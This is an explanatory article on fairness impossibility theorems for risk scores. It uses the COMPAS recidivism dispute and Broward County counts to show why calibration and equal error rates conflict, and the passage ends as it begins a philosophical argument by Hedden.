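# Fairness impossibility results and whether deployers of risk scores must say which fairness criterion they gave up

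## The COMPAS dispute and the fairness measures it turned on

A risk score is a number or level that estimates how likely a person is to do or undergo something, such as being rearrested within two years. Courts consult risk scores when they set bail, and lenders and hospitals use similar scores for their own decisions. The developer builds the score, and the deployer is the court, agency or firm that uses it on people. Analysts usually check whether a score treats two groups fairly by comparing some measure of how well it works in each. A fairness criterion requires that measure to be the same in both groups. Several criteria look reasonable on their own, but researchers have proved that an imperfect score cannot meet certain combinations of them when the predicted event is more common in one group than in the other. A deployer therefore gives up one criterion to keep another, knowingly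 or not, and may never tell the people it scores which one it gave up.

The conflict became public through COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that American courts and jails use to predict reoffending. On 23 May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied in July that the score was fair, and in September three outside researchers largely agreed with the company. All the analyses used ProPublica's data, and none miscalculated the central figures.

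### How COMPAS works and who uses it

Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. They sold it in 2011 to a Toronto conglomerate, and it now operates as equivant. The company's COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. Defendants answer some, and staff fill in others from criminal records. None is about race, though Angwin and colleagues drew attention to items on whether a defendant's parent ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Brennan told them that leaving out everything that correlates with race, such as poverty and joblessness, reduces accuracy.

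Most of the 137 COMPAS items are not used to predict crime. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant complained that a 2018 journal article had treated all of them as inputs to the risk score, when the great majority measure "needs" such as treatment for addiction. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) lists only five inputs to the scale for violent reoffending: history of violence, history of noncompliance, vocational or educational problems, current age, and age at first arrest. The company publishes which variables enter each scale but keeps their weights secret.

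The software converts a person's raw total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the totals of a reference population. A score of 7 is therefore a rank, not a 70% probability. Scores of 1 to 4 are "low" risk, 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", although Severson notes that the thresholds can vary by jurisdiction.

Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008, hoping to relieve jail crowding. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, and judges saw the scores when they decided whom to release before trial. The judge who oversaw most of those hearings told Angwin and colleagues that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections introduced COMPAS statewide in 2012 and attached the results to the confidential reports that judges read before sentencing. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers the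 same kind of report. It is less clear how closely judges follow the score. In a student thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) combined Wisconsin corrections data with interviews and found that risk level may not correspond to sentence length.

COMPAS is still in use. The jail that Severson studied, in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, scores inmates within 72 hours of admission and uses the result to decide how securely to house them. The outcome of interest there is misconduct inside the jail, not rearrest after release. Severson's analysis covers 40,170 bookings between April 2021 and December 2024, and the study plan lists comparisons by age and sex but not race. The Broward data, on people scored in 2013 and 2014, provide little evidence about how often COMPAS errs in New Mexico today, where the population, the outcome and possibly the thresholds are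 different.

### The Broward counts

ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*) obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth to about 80,000 criminal records. When they checked 400 random cases, 3.75% were wrongly matched. For the error analysis they kept the 7,214 people with two full years of follow-up, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

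The figures in this dispute measure rearrest, not reoffending itself. Larson and colleagues counted a person as a recidivist if a new arrest followed within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, some municipal offences and arrests for missing a court date. Their data therefore count a burglar who was never caught as a non-recidivist and an innocent person who was arrested as a recidivist. If police arrest Black and white offenders at different rates, some of the gap between the groups reflects policing, but we can't tell how much from the records. This affects every figure below, whichever side it favours, so "recidivist" is best read as "rearrested" throughout.

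The analysis also needs a cutoff, the score above which a person counts as higher risk. Larson and colleagues set it at 4, which groups medium and high scores together. Northpointe had told practitioners in its guide that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores. With that cutoff, each defendant falls into one of four cells.

| Outcome within two years, and label | Black defendants | White defendants |
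|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, lower risk (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, lower risk (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher risk (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted event occurs. The false positive rate is the share labelled higher risk among people for whom the event does not occur. The false negative rate is the share labelled lower risk among people for whom it does. A score has equal error rates, also called "error rate balance" or "equalized odds", when each of these two rates is the same in every group. It has predictive parity when, among people labelled higher risk, the share for whom the event occurs is the same in every group. Overall accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct.

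| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 2,359 of 3,696 = 63.8% | 1,644 of 2,454 = 67.0% |

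ProPublica's case rests on the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. (ProPublica printed the Black false positive rate as 44.9%, apparently by rounding 44.85 a second time.) Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely to have been labelled lower risk. The separate score for violent crime showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 38% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants. That score was also a much weaker predictor, as only about one in five of the people it marked as higher risk were later arrested for a violent offence.

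### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. Its main defence was predictive parity. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of the Black defendants and 41% of the white defendants did not reoffend. These percentages come from the same table as ProPublica's, but with different denominators. ProPublica divided the number of Black defendants who were labelled higher risk and did not reoffend (805) by the number who were not rearrested (1,795). Northpointe divided it by the number who were labelled higher risk (2,174), which gives 37%. The corresponding 349 white defendants are 23.5% of the 1,488 who were not rearrested and 41% of the 854 who were labelled higher risk. On Northpointe's measure, the label is wrong slightly more often for white defendants, but the difference of four percentage points falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance,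 so predictive parity holds approximately.

Northpointe preferred its own denominator because it considered ProPublica's error rates to be of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge at a bail hearing knows a defendant's label, so the judge can use the chance that a person with that label will be rearrested. A false positive rate describes the people who will not be rearrested, and nobody at the hearing can tell which defendants those are. Northpointe added that an unbiased rule should be expected to produce unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of scores.

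In its answer, ProPublica repeated its finding that about 60% of higher-risk defendants in both groups were rearrested, and it accepted that a group with more arrests will have more people above the cutoff. It objected that the company considered only the judge's perspective. Defendants who will not reoffend have an interest in not being mistaken for people who will, and in Broward that mistake was almost twice as common for Black defendants as for white defendants. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's.

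ProPublica also compared the number of defendants labeled higher-risk with the number rearrested. In its data, 59% of Black defendants were labeled higher-risk and 51% were rearrested, while 35% of white defendants were labeled higher-risk and 39% were rearrested. COMPAS put 273 more Black defendants above the cutoff than were later rearrested, and 112 fewer white defendants. These gaps depend heavily on where the cutoff lies, as the next set of critics inadvertently showed.

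The two denominators are easy to confuse, and ProPublica itself confused them. *Machine Bias* printed 44.9% beside the words "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which a reader could take to mean that 44.9% of Black defendants with the label did not reoffend, when the figure for that is 37%. ProPublica made this mistake in a passage of its reply to Northpointe, giving 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants who were misclassified. *Machine Bias* also reported that COMPAS "correctly predicts recidivism 61 percent of the time", but 61% is the share of all defendants labelled higher risk who were rearrested (2,035 of 3,317). Accuracy for the full sample was 65%.

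ProPublica also misread the likelihood ratios in a second, point-by-point reply. A likelihood ratio here is the share of rearrested people who had the higher-risk label, divided by the share of people not rearrested who had it. It is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own counts show the opposite. A likelihood ratio gives the factor by which the label raises the odds of rearrest, and the two groups start from different odds. For Black defendants, the starting odds are 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06 to 1, and multiplying by 1.61 gives about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. For white defendants, the starting odds are 0.65 to 1, and multiplying by 2.23 gives about 1.45 to 1, or 59%. The label is more informative about white defendants, but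 Black defendants who have it are still rearrested slightly more often.

These slips do not affect the false positive and false negative rates, which are correct, as are Northpointe's percentages. With base rates of 51% and 39%, an imperfect score could not have met both sides' fairness criteria, as mathematical work published soon afterwards showed.

### The rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

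In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published an angrier response, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in *Federal Probation*, a journal of the federal courts. They reanalysed a smaller file of ProPublica's data, covering 5,278 Black and white defendants, and found no evidence of racial bias. They stressed that they endorsed neither COMPAS nor the use of risk scores at sentencing, but worried that a badly argued charge of bias would push courts back to unaided judgement, which decades of research had found to be less accurate, and would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment.

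One objection to ProPublica's analysis was that it tested COMPAS on the wrong people. Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, whereas the Broward sample consists of defendants awaiting trial. This is a fair point about the tool, but Broward was itself giving these scores to judges at pretrial hearings. If the population was wrong, the county made that error before ProPublica did, and the measured rates describe what its defendants faced.

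Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's regressions. Larson and colleagues had found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score after controlling for age, sex, criminal history and later rearrest. The critics replied that a difference in average scores does not prove bias if the groups are rearrested at different rates, and that predicting a score from a later event reverses the variables. This reply addresses the average scores but is less effective against the control for later rearrest, because false positive rates also compare people with the same eventual outcome, and the two sides disagree about whether that comparison matters. The critics were clearly right about another regression, in which ProPublica had inferred a racial difference from a result with a p-value of 0.0578, above the conventional 0.05 threshold even with a sample of more than 10,000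 people.

Flores and colleagues' most instructive complaint is about ProPublica's cutoff. COMPAS has three risk bands, low, medium and high, and ProPublica merged medium with high. Flores and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis with medium merged with low, and did so on their own sample.

| Flores and colleagues' sample | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, medium and high as higher risk | 42% | 22% |
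| False positive rate, only high as higher risk | 14% | 5% |
| False negative rate, medium and high as higher risk | 28% | 50% |
| False negative rate, only high as higher risk | 62% | 80% |
| Rearrested among higher risk, medium and high | 65% | 59% |
| Rearrested among higher risk, only high | 75% | 73% |

They concluded that the results form "a somewhat different pattern". ProPublica, which had found 16% against 5% in its own run with the stricter cutoff, took it as a sign that the disparity was worse. Both readings have some basis, because the gap in false positive rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9 while the ratio grows from about two to one to about three to one. Fewer people are wrongly labelled under the stricter cutoff, but Black defendants make up a larger share of those who are. ProPublica's claim of over-labelling, which rests on comparing labels with arrests, does not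 hold under the stricter cutoff. In this sample 845 Black defendants have the label and 1,661 were rearrested, so the number labelled no longer exceeds the number rearrested.

Flores and colleagues based their case for fairness mainly on the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a test is unbiased if a given score corresponds to the same average outcome in each group. They found that COMPAS met this standard and ranked people by risk about equally well in both groups. Neither finding conflicts with ProPublica's error rates, because neither is a measure of error rates.

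### Calibration is a different property from predictive parity

Flores and colleagues applied a standard close to calibration within groups, which many accounts of the dispute equate with predictive parity. A score is calibrated within groups if, among people in each group with a given score, the share for whom the event occurs equals the probability the score represents. If a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of rearrest, for example, calibration requires that 60 of every 100 Black defendants with that score are rearrested, and 60 of every 100 white defendants. Calibration applies to each score separately and needs no cutoff, while predictive parity takes everyone above a cutoff and compares their average rearrest rate across groups.

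A score can satisfy either calibration or predictive parity without satisfying the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose a calibrated score gives everyone above the cutoff either 0.6 or 0.9. Group A has 100 people at each value, so 60 plus 90 of them are rearrested, or 75%. Group B has 160 people at 0.6 and 40 at 0.9, so 96 plus 36 are rearrested, or 66%. Each value corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups, but predictive parity fails by nine percentage points because group B has fewer people at 0.9. Now suppose instead that group B has 100 people at each value and that 75 of each hundred are rearrested. Predictive parity holds exactly at 75%, but neither value matches group B's actual rearrest rate.

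COMPAS complicates the matter because its ten-point score states no probability, so calibration in the strict sense cannot be tested on it directly. What one can test is whether the same score goes with the same rearrest rate in both groups. The table of counts permits only a crude version. Among defendants labelled lower risk, 35.0% of the Black ones were rearrested (532 of 1,522) and 28.8% of the white ones (461 of 1,600), and among those labelled higher risk the figures are the 63.0% and 59.1% already given. Flores and colleagues give rates for all three bands:

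| Band | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent offence, Black | Violent offence, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% | 27% | 22% |
| High | 75% | 73% | 47% | 38% |

Black and white defendants in the medium and high bands had similar rates of rearrest for any offense. The six-point gap in the low band is too large to attribute to chance, but it does not by itself show that Black and white defendants with the same score had different rearrest rates. Each band covers several scores, and white defendants in Broward clustered at the lowest ones while Black defendants were spread evenly across the scale. Within the low band, Black defendants were therefore probably more likely to have a 3 or 4, and white defendants a 1. When Flores and colleagues used the full ten-point score in a regression, Black defendants had 1.09 times the odds of rearrest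 of white defendants with the same score, a difference that was not statistically significant.

But that regression also adjusted for age and sex, and a judge who looks only at the score makes no such adjustment. The evidence that scores mean the same thing for both groups is weaker for the violence score. Black defendants had higher rates of violent rearrest in every band, and in the regression their odds were 1.24 times those of white defendants with the same score, age and sex. Flores and colleagues reported this as no difference because it was also not significant, but there were far fewer violent arrests, so the test was less likely to detect a difference. Where the scores do differ in meaning, a given band goes with somewhat more arrests among Black defendants than among white ones, which is the opposite direction from ProPublica's complaint.

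## Why calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold

While Northpointe and ProPublica argued over which criterion COMPAS should meet, several groups of researchers independently proved that no imperfect score could have met both criteria in Broward. The proofs require only school algebra, and the same algebra shows how much of the gap in COMPAS's error rates was unavoidable.

### Three conditions and two exceptions

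Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that state a probability for each person. They called people for whom the event occurs positives and everyone else negatives, and they set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, among people with a score of v, a share v are positives.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.
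- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores that have no cutoff. If scores could only be 0 or 1, the average score among negatives would be the false positive rate, and the average score among positives would be one minus the false negative rate.

By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. Under perfect prediction, every positive gets a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0, which meets all the conditions. With equal base rates, a developer can meet them by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that score cannot tell people apart. Other scores may still fail the conditions even when base rates are equal.

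To prove the theorem, take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them are positives. If the score is calibrated, 100 people with a score of 0.3 include 30 positives, and their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of positives, pN. Now split that total by outcome. If y is the average score among positives and x the average among negatives, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

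x = (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − y).

For each group, this equation describes a straight line whose slope depends on the base rate. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y, so the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. If the base rates differ, the lines meet only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and any point on them satisfies the balance conditions.

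Suppose a calibrated score averaged 0.6 among rearrested defendants of each race. Given Broward's base rates, it would have to average 0.42 among Black defendants who were not rearrested and 0.26 among white defendants who were not. A developer could lower Black defendants' scores until the averages matched, but a stated risk of 40% would then no longer mean a 40% chance of rearrest for them.

The proof does not depend on how the developer produces the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues allowed the score to use group membership and to assign people partly at random. They even assumed that the developer knows the true probability of the event for every combination of recorded characteristics. The theorem also covers human judgement, as Raghavan stressed in a later survey, *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024), so a judge who estimates risk without software faces the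 same three conditions. Prediction in this field is far from perfect. By Northpointe's own analysis, COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the time, a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not.

### Chouldechova's identity and the Broward table

Judges and jail staff often work with a label such as "higher risk" instead of a probability. For such labels, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses one equation to relate predictive parity to the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). Predictive parity requires groups to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of higher-risk labels that prove right.

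In a group of N people there are (1 − FNR) × pN true positives and FPR × (1 − p)N false positives. Among people with the higher-risk label, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong labels for every right one, and this ratio must equal the false positives divided by the true positives. Solving for FPR gives

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR).

The Broward counts satisfy the equation, as any such table must. For Black defendants the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is 0.448. For white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, and their product is 0.235. These products are the false positive rates that ProPublica reported.

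If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, only the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ. The one exception, which the theorem about scores does not have, is a label that is never wrong when it marks someone as higher risk. Its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 whatever the base rate, so it could miss half the positives in each group and still have predictive parity and equal error rates. This is possible because predictive parity concerns only the higher-risk label. People labeled lower risk would still be rearrested at different rates in the two groups. No real recidivism score has a PPV close to 1.

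The equation also shows what equal error rates would have meant in Broward. Suppose COMPAS had labelled Black defendants with the error rates it had for white defendants, a false positive rate of 23.5% and a false negative rate of 47.7%. Of the 1,901 rearrested Black defendants, about 994 would have had the higher-risk label, and so would about 421 of the 1,795 who were not rearrested. The label would then have been right for 994 of the 1,415 Black defendants who received it, or 70%, against 59% for white defendants. Among those with the lower-risk label, police would have rearrested 40% of the Black defendants and 29% of the white ones. A judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret the same label differently by the defendant's race, which is what calibration is meant to prevent.

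### What the base rates force and what they leave open

Predictive parity can hold alongside one equal error rate, but not both. The table below keeps the actual figures for white defendants and uses Chouldechova's equation to calculate the label's figures for Black defendants if two measures at a time were equal across the groups.

| Label | False positive rate | False negative rate | Higher-risk labels that prove right |
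|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, actual | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| Black defendants, actual | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Black defendants, both error rates matched | 23.5% | 47.7% | 70.2% |
| Black defendants, PPV and false negative rate matched | 38.3% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| Black defendants, PPV and false positive rate matched | 23.5% | 68.0% | 59.1% |

In the last row, the false negative gap reverses, and the label misses rearrested Black defendants more often than rearrested white ones. So the base rates alone do not produce the pattern ProPublica found. They force some imbalance, and the choice of score and cutoff determines which error it affects and by how much.

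The size of the gap is also only partly forced. COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and the equation splits this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates multiplies it by 1.63. A larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants received the label, which multiplies it by 1.38. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants multiplies it by 0.85. If PPV and the false negative rate had both been equal across the two groups, the ratio would have been 1.63, as with false positive rates of 38.3% and 23.5%.

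Moving the cutoff also changes the gap in error rates, as it did when Flores and colleagues counted only the high band as higher risk. Chouldechova found that COMPAS has predictive parity at every cutoff from 4 upwards, so some imbalance in error rates is inevitable at all of them.

Some gaps in error rates have nothing to do with base rates. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that limited data can leave a predictor worse for one group than for another even when a perfectly accurate rule exists, because small groups supply few examples to learn from. A model too simple to capture one group's pattern can have the same effect. A deployer who cites the impossibility theorems to explain a gap therefore explains at most the part that unequal base rates force on a calibrated score. More data or a better model might reduce the rest.

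### How much room small gaps leave

No one expects real data to meet the three conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score meets all three conditions to within a small relative error ε, then prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal. As ε shrinks towards zero, prediction must be closer to perfect or the base rates closer to equal.

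For a score that is exactly calibrated, a little more algebra shows how large the gaps have to be. Call the gap in average score between Black and white positives the positive gap, and the one between Black and white negatives the negative gap. Subtracting one group's calibration equation from the other's gives

p_B × (positive gap) + (1 − p_B) × (negative gap) = (p_B − p_W) × (1 − s),

where p_B and p_W are the two base rates and s is the difference between the average scores of white positives and white negatives. The right side is zero only if the base rates are equal or if s is 1, which are the theorem's two exceptions. In Broward the base rates differ by 12 percentage points. If a calibrated score had s = 0.2, the weighted average of the two gaps would be just under 10 points. Closing one of them completely would roughly double the other.

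The gaps in error rates that calibration forces are, on average, no larger than the difference in base rates. If two groups' base rates differ by only two percentage points, a calibrated score can have gaps too small for most people to care about.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues argued in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that people who build scores are usually content with approximate fairness, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. They set a tolerance for each measure and asked which combinations of error rates were possible within it. In their analysis and in tests on five real datasets, they found many models that came close to equality on both error rates and PPV, even when base rates differed moderately. This tended to be easier when the deployer could select only a few people, for instance when the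 number of loans was limited.

Bell and colleagues derive a closed-form formula, but it does less to resolve the conflict than it appears to, because it uses overall accuracy in place of PPV. Accuracy does not conflict with equal error rates in the same way. If a label's false positive and false negative rates are both 30% in every group, its accuracy is 70% in every group, whatever the base rates, so both the error rates and the accuracy are exactly equal with no tolerance needed. For the harder combination of equal error rates and equal PPV, Bell and colleagues had no such formula and relied on computation.

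The Broward figures allow a rough check of that harder combination. Suppose a deployer keeps the white defendants' figures and accepts a gap of up to five points between the groups on each measure. A label for Black defendants with a false positive rate of 28.5% and a false negative rate of 52.7% would have a PPV of 63.8%, which is within five points of the white figures on all three measures. If the error rates could differ by only two points each, the PPV for Black defendants would be at least 67.7%, more than eight points above the white figure. Whether the conflict disappears in Broward therefore depends on whether a five-point gap counts as fair.

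The five-point solution would also flag only 47% of rearrested Black defendants. In Flores and colleagues' sample, COMPAS flagged 38% of them at a false positive rate of 14% and 72% at a rate of 42%, so it could probably flag more than half at a rate of 28.5%. Part of the agreement between the groups therefore comes from using a worse label for Black defendants.

The two papers are compatible because the approximate theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, while Bell and colleagues describe what is possible within a fixed tolerance.

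### Ways out and what they cost

The most direct way to equalise error rates is to give each group its own cutoff. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a method that leaves the score unchanged and picks a cutoff for each group so that the error rates match, with some randomness where no fixed cutoff gives exactly the right rates. As Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out, the method does not require calibration, so the theorem does not rule it out.

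We can estimate roughly how this would work with COMPAS from Flores and colleagues' figures. If every white defendant in the medium or high band is labelled higher risk, the error rates for white defendants are 22% and 50%. If the label also goes to every Black defendant in the high band and a random two in seven in the medium band, the error rates for Black defendants are about 22% and 52%. In the full Broward data, matching the white error rates would cut the share of Black defendants labelled higher risk from 59% to 38%, close to the 35% for white defendants. But white defendants in the medium band would always get the label, while most Black defendants in that band would not. The deployer would also have to record each defendant's race and use it in the decision, and Raghavan notes that there is legal and moral pressure against relying on such attributes.

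Separate cutoffs can also affect public safety. If a court can detain a fixed number of people and wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible, it should detain those with the highest risk, whatever their group. Any other set of cutoffs releases some people who are riskier than some of those it detains. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimated the effect on the Broward data, assuming that the court detains 30% of defendants. Under statistical parity, which here means detaining the same share of each group, it estimated that released defendants would commit 9% more violent crime, and that 17% of detainees would be low-risk people whom a rule based on safety alone would release. These figures do not measure the effect of equal error rates, which are a different requirement. They also compare statistical parity with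 a rule that considers only public safety. Courts do not currently decide that way, so the 9% does not predict what would happen if a court changed its present practice.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines how far a deployer can equalize error rates while keeping the score calibrated. It measures errors by average scores, as in the balance conditions, and shows that a calibrated score can equalize only one measure across groups: false positives, false negatives, or one weighted combination of the two. To equalize it, the deployer has to make the score less accurate for the group it predicts better. The method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because those members' average risk is the base rate, but it contains less information.

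Equalizing the average score among negatives can remove much of the information in the scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that a calibrated score averages 0.38 among negatives in group A and 0.32 among negatives in group B, and that group B has a base rate of 40%. Giving everyone in group B a score of 0.40 would raise the average among its negatives to 0.40. To raise it to 0.38, the deployer has to replace the individual scores of three quarters of the people in group B with 0.40, which doesn't benefit group A. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method reaches the same equality with fewer errors, as long as the original scores are the best available.

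Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise one measure of error between groups on three datasets while keeping the scores calibrated. For predicting income, they could equalise false negatives between men and women, but the gap in false positives grew. For predicting heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, they equalised a weighted cost of the two errors with almost no change, because the costs were already close. On COMPAS, they could not equalise false positives. The average score among Black defendants who were not rearrested was too high for white defendants to match, even if every white defendant had received the white base rate as a score. They thought the only meaningful improvement there was a more accurate score for Black defendants, through more data or more relevant inputs.

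Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a less obvious way around the theorem, which applies when calibration and equal error rates are both required of the same output. They required calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decisions made by applying a cutoff to it.

The hypothetical Broward label from earlier shows how this can work. If it gives both groups the white error rates, 70% of Black defendants labelled higher risk and 40% of those labelled lower risk would be rearrested, against 59% and 29% of white defendants. If those four percentages replace the labels as scores, the scores are calibrated, because each equals the rearrest rate of the people who have it. A judge who treats everyone above 50% as higher risk, regardless of race, recreates the original labels and so has equal error rates. More generally, the rearrest rate in each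 group must be at or above the cutoff among people labelled higher risk and below it among people labelled lower risk. The desired error rates must also be achievable with the available data, so more informative data makes a solution more likely. When applied to COMPAS, the method removed the error-rate gap while keeping the scores calibrated.

This is consistent with the failure of Pleiss and colleagues' method on COMPAS, because that method required equal average scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar required only the same share of people on each side of one cutoff.

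The equality depends on that cutoff, however. With the four scores above, a judge who used a cutoff of 65% would label some Black defendants higher risk but no white defendants. At 35%, the judge would label every Black defendant higher risk. Reich and Vijaykumar derive the cutoff from how bad each error is relative to the other: if a false positive is k times as bad as a false negative, the best cutoff is k / (k + 1), or 50% when the two are equally bad. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Even the lowest of these implies a cutoff of about 28%, which is below all four scores, so the judge would label everyone higher risk. Raghavan objects that the method needs a human to apply the cutoff mechanically, which may not be acceptable in practice. The method also still violates predictive parity, since higher-risk labels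 are right 70% of the time for one group and 59% for the other, and it will generally lower accuracy.

Raghavan describes proposals in which software passes some cases to a human and scores only the rest. If the scored cases have equal base rates in both groups, the software can meet all three conditions on them. The theorem still applies to the whole process, because the human's errors on the other cases count too.

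*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, developers cannot fully avoid the conflict by removing every trace of group membership from the data before they build a score. If the processed data look the same in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, they contain no information about the outcome. Data that look only approximately the same can keep some predictive value, but the more the base rates differ, the larger the remaining group differences must be to keep the same predictive value.

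### No finite checklist certifies fairness

The earlier theorems show that particular criteria conflict. Researchers on educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount, and more have followed since 2016. Their own main theorem shows that, if the data for the two groups differ at all, a score that meets every fairness criterion on a finite list will still fail some other criterion.

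Here a criterion requires the average of some quantity, computed for each person, to be the same in both groups. The quantity might be whether a person's score is above 5. If 30% of each group score above 5, this criterion holds. But if all of those people have a 6 in one group and a 9 in the other, the same comparison at a cutoff of 8 fails. One can also require equality at a cutoff of 8, but the groups' scores may still differ in some other way.

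The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion corresponds to one direction in that space and holds if the arrow is at right angles to it. Even if every criterion on the list holds, the arrow still has length because the groups differ, so a new criterion in the arrow's own direction will fail. The argument does not require unequal base rates. It also covers criteria that compare people with the same outcome, such as equal error rates, if the arrow represents the difference between the groups' members with that outcome.

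The theorem has limits that matter for risk scores. The criterion that fails may be one that nobody has reason to care about, and Matsui Smola and Smola say that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. They consider two groups and a binary outcome, and they leave aside fairness between individuals and causal definitions of fairness. A finite list of criteria can also be enough if the data take only finitely many values. COMPAS has ten score levels and therefore nine cutoffs, so comparing both error rates at all nine determines whether people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, but not whether their other characteristics differ. Longer lists also help. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the two best-chosen criteria was too small to measure.

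The older conflicts are the more immediate problem for a deployer who claims to have given up only one fairness criterion. Matsui Smola and Smola compare three requirements: that both groups have the same distribution of scores, that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and that a given score corresponds to the same event rate in both groups. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can meet at most one of these. A deployer who keeps the last, a form of calibration, has therefore given up the other two. In Broward, COMPAS roughly met predictive parity, but both error rates differed between the groups, as did the share of each group labelled higher risk. Whether that counts as one, two or three lost criteria depends on how the criteria are listed. Nobody can check a claim to have given up only one unless the deployer also names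 the criteria it tested, the cutoffs it used and the size of the gap it was willing to ignore.

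## Whether unequal error rates are a loss of fairness

Calling unequal error rates a sacrifice assumes that equal error rates were worth having. Some philosophers reject that assumption. They argue that a score can fail most of the fairness criteria without treating anyone unfairly, so the impossibility theorems show a conflict between one real requirement, calibration, and several spurious ones. Critics reply that the examples behind this argument are too unlike courts and banks, or that there is no better reason to require calibration than to require the criteria it conflicts with.

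### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, collects eleven criteria from the literature. Three apply to scores that state a probability: calibration within groups and the two balance conditions. The other eight apply to labels, and include equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity. Hedden asks whether any of the eleven is necessary for fairness, meaning that no score could fail it and still be fair. By unfairness he means unfairness to individuals in virtue of their membership in a group. His argument runs as follows:

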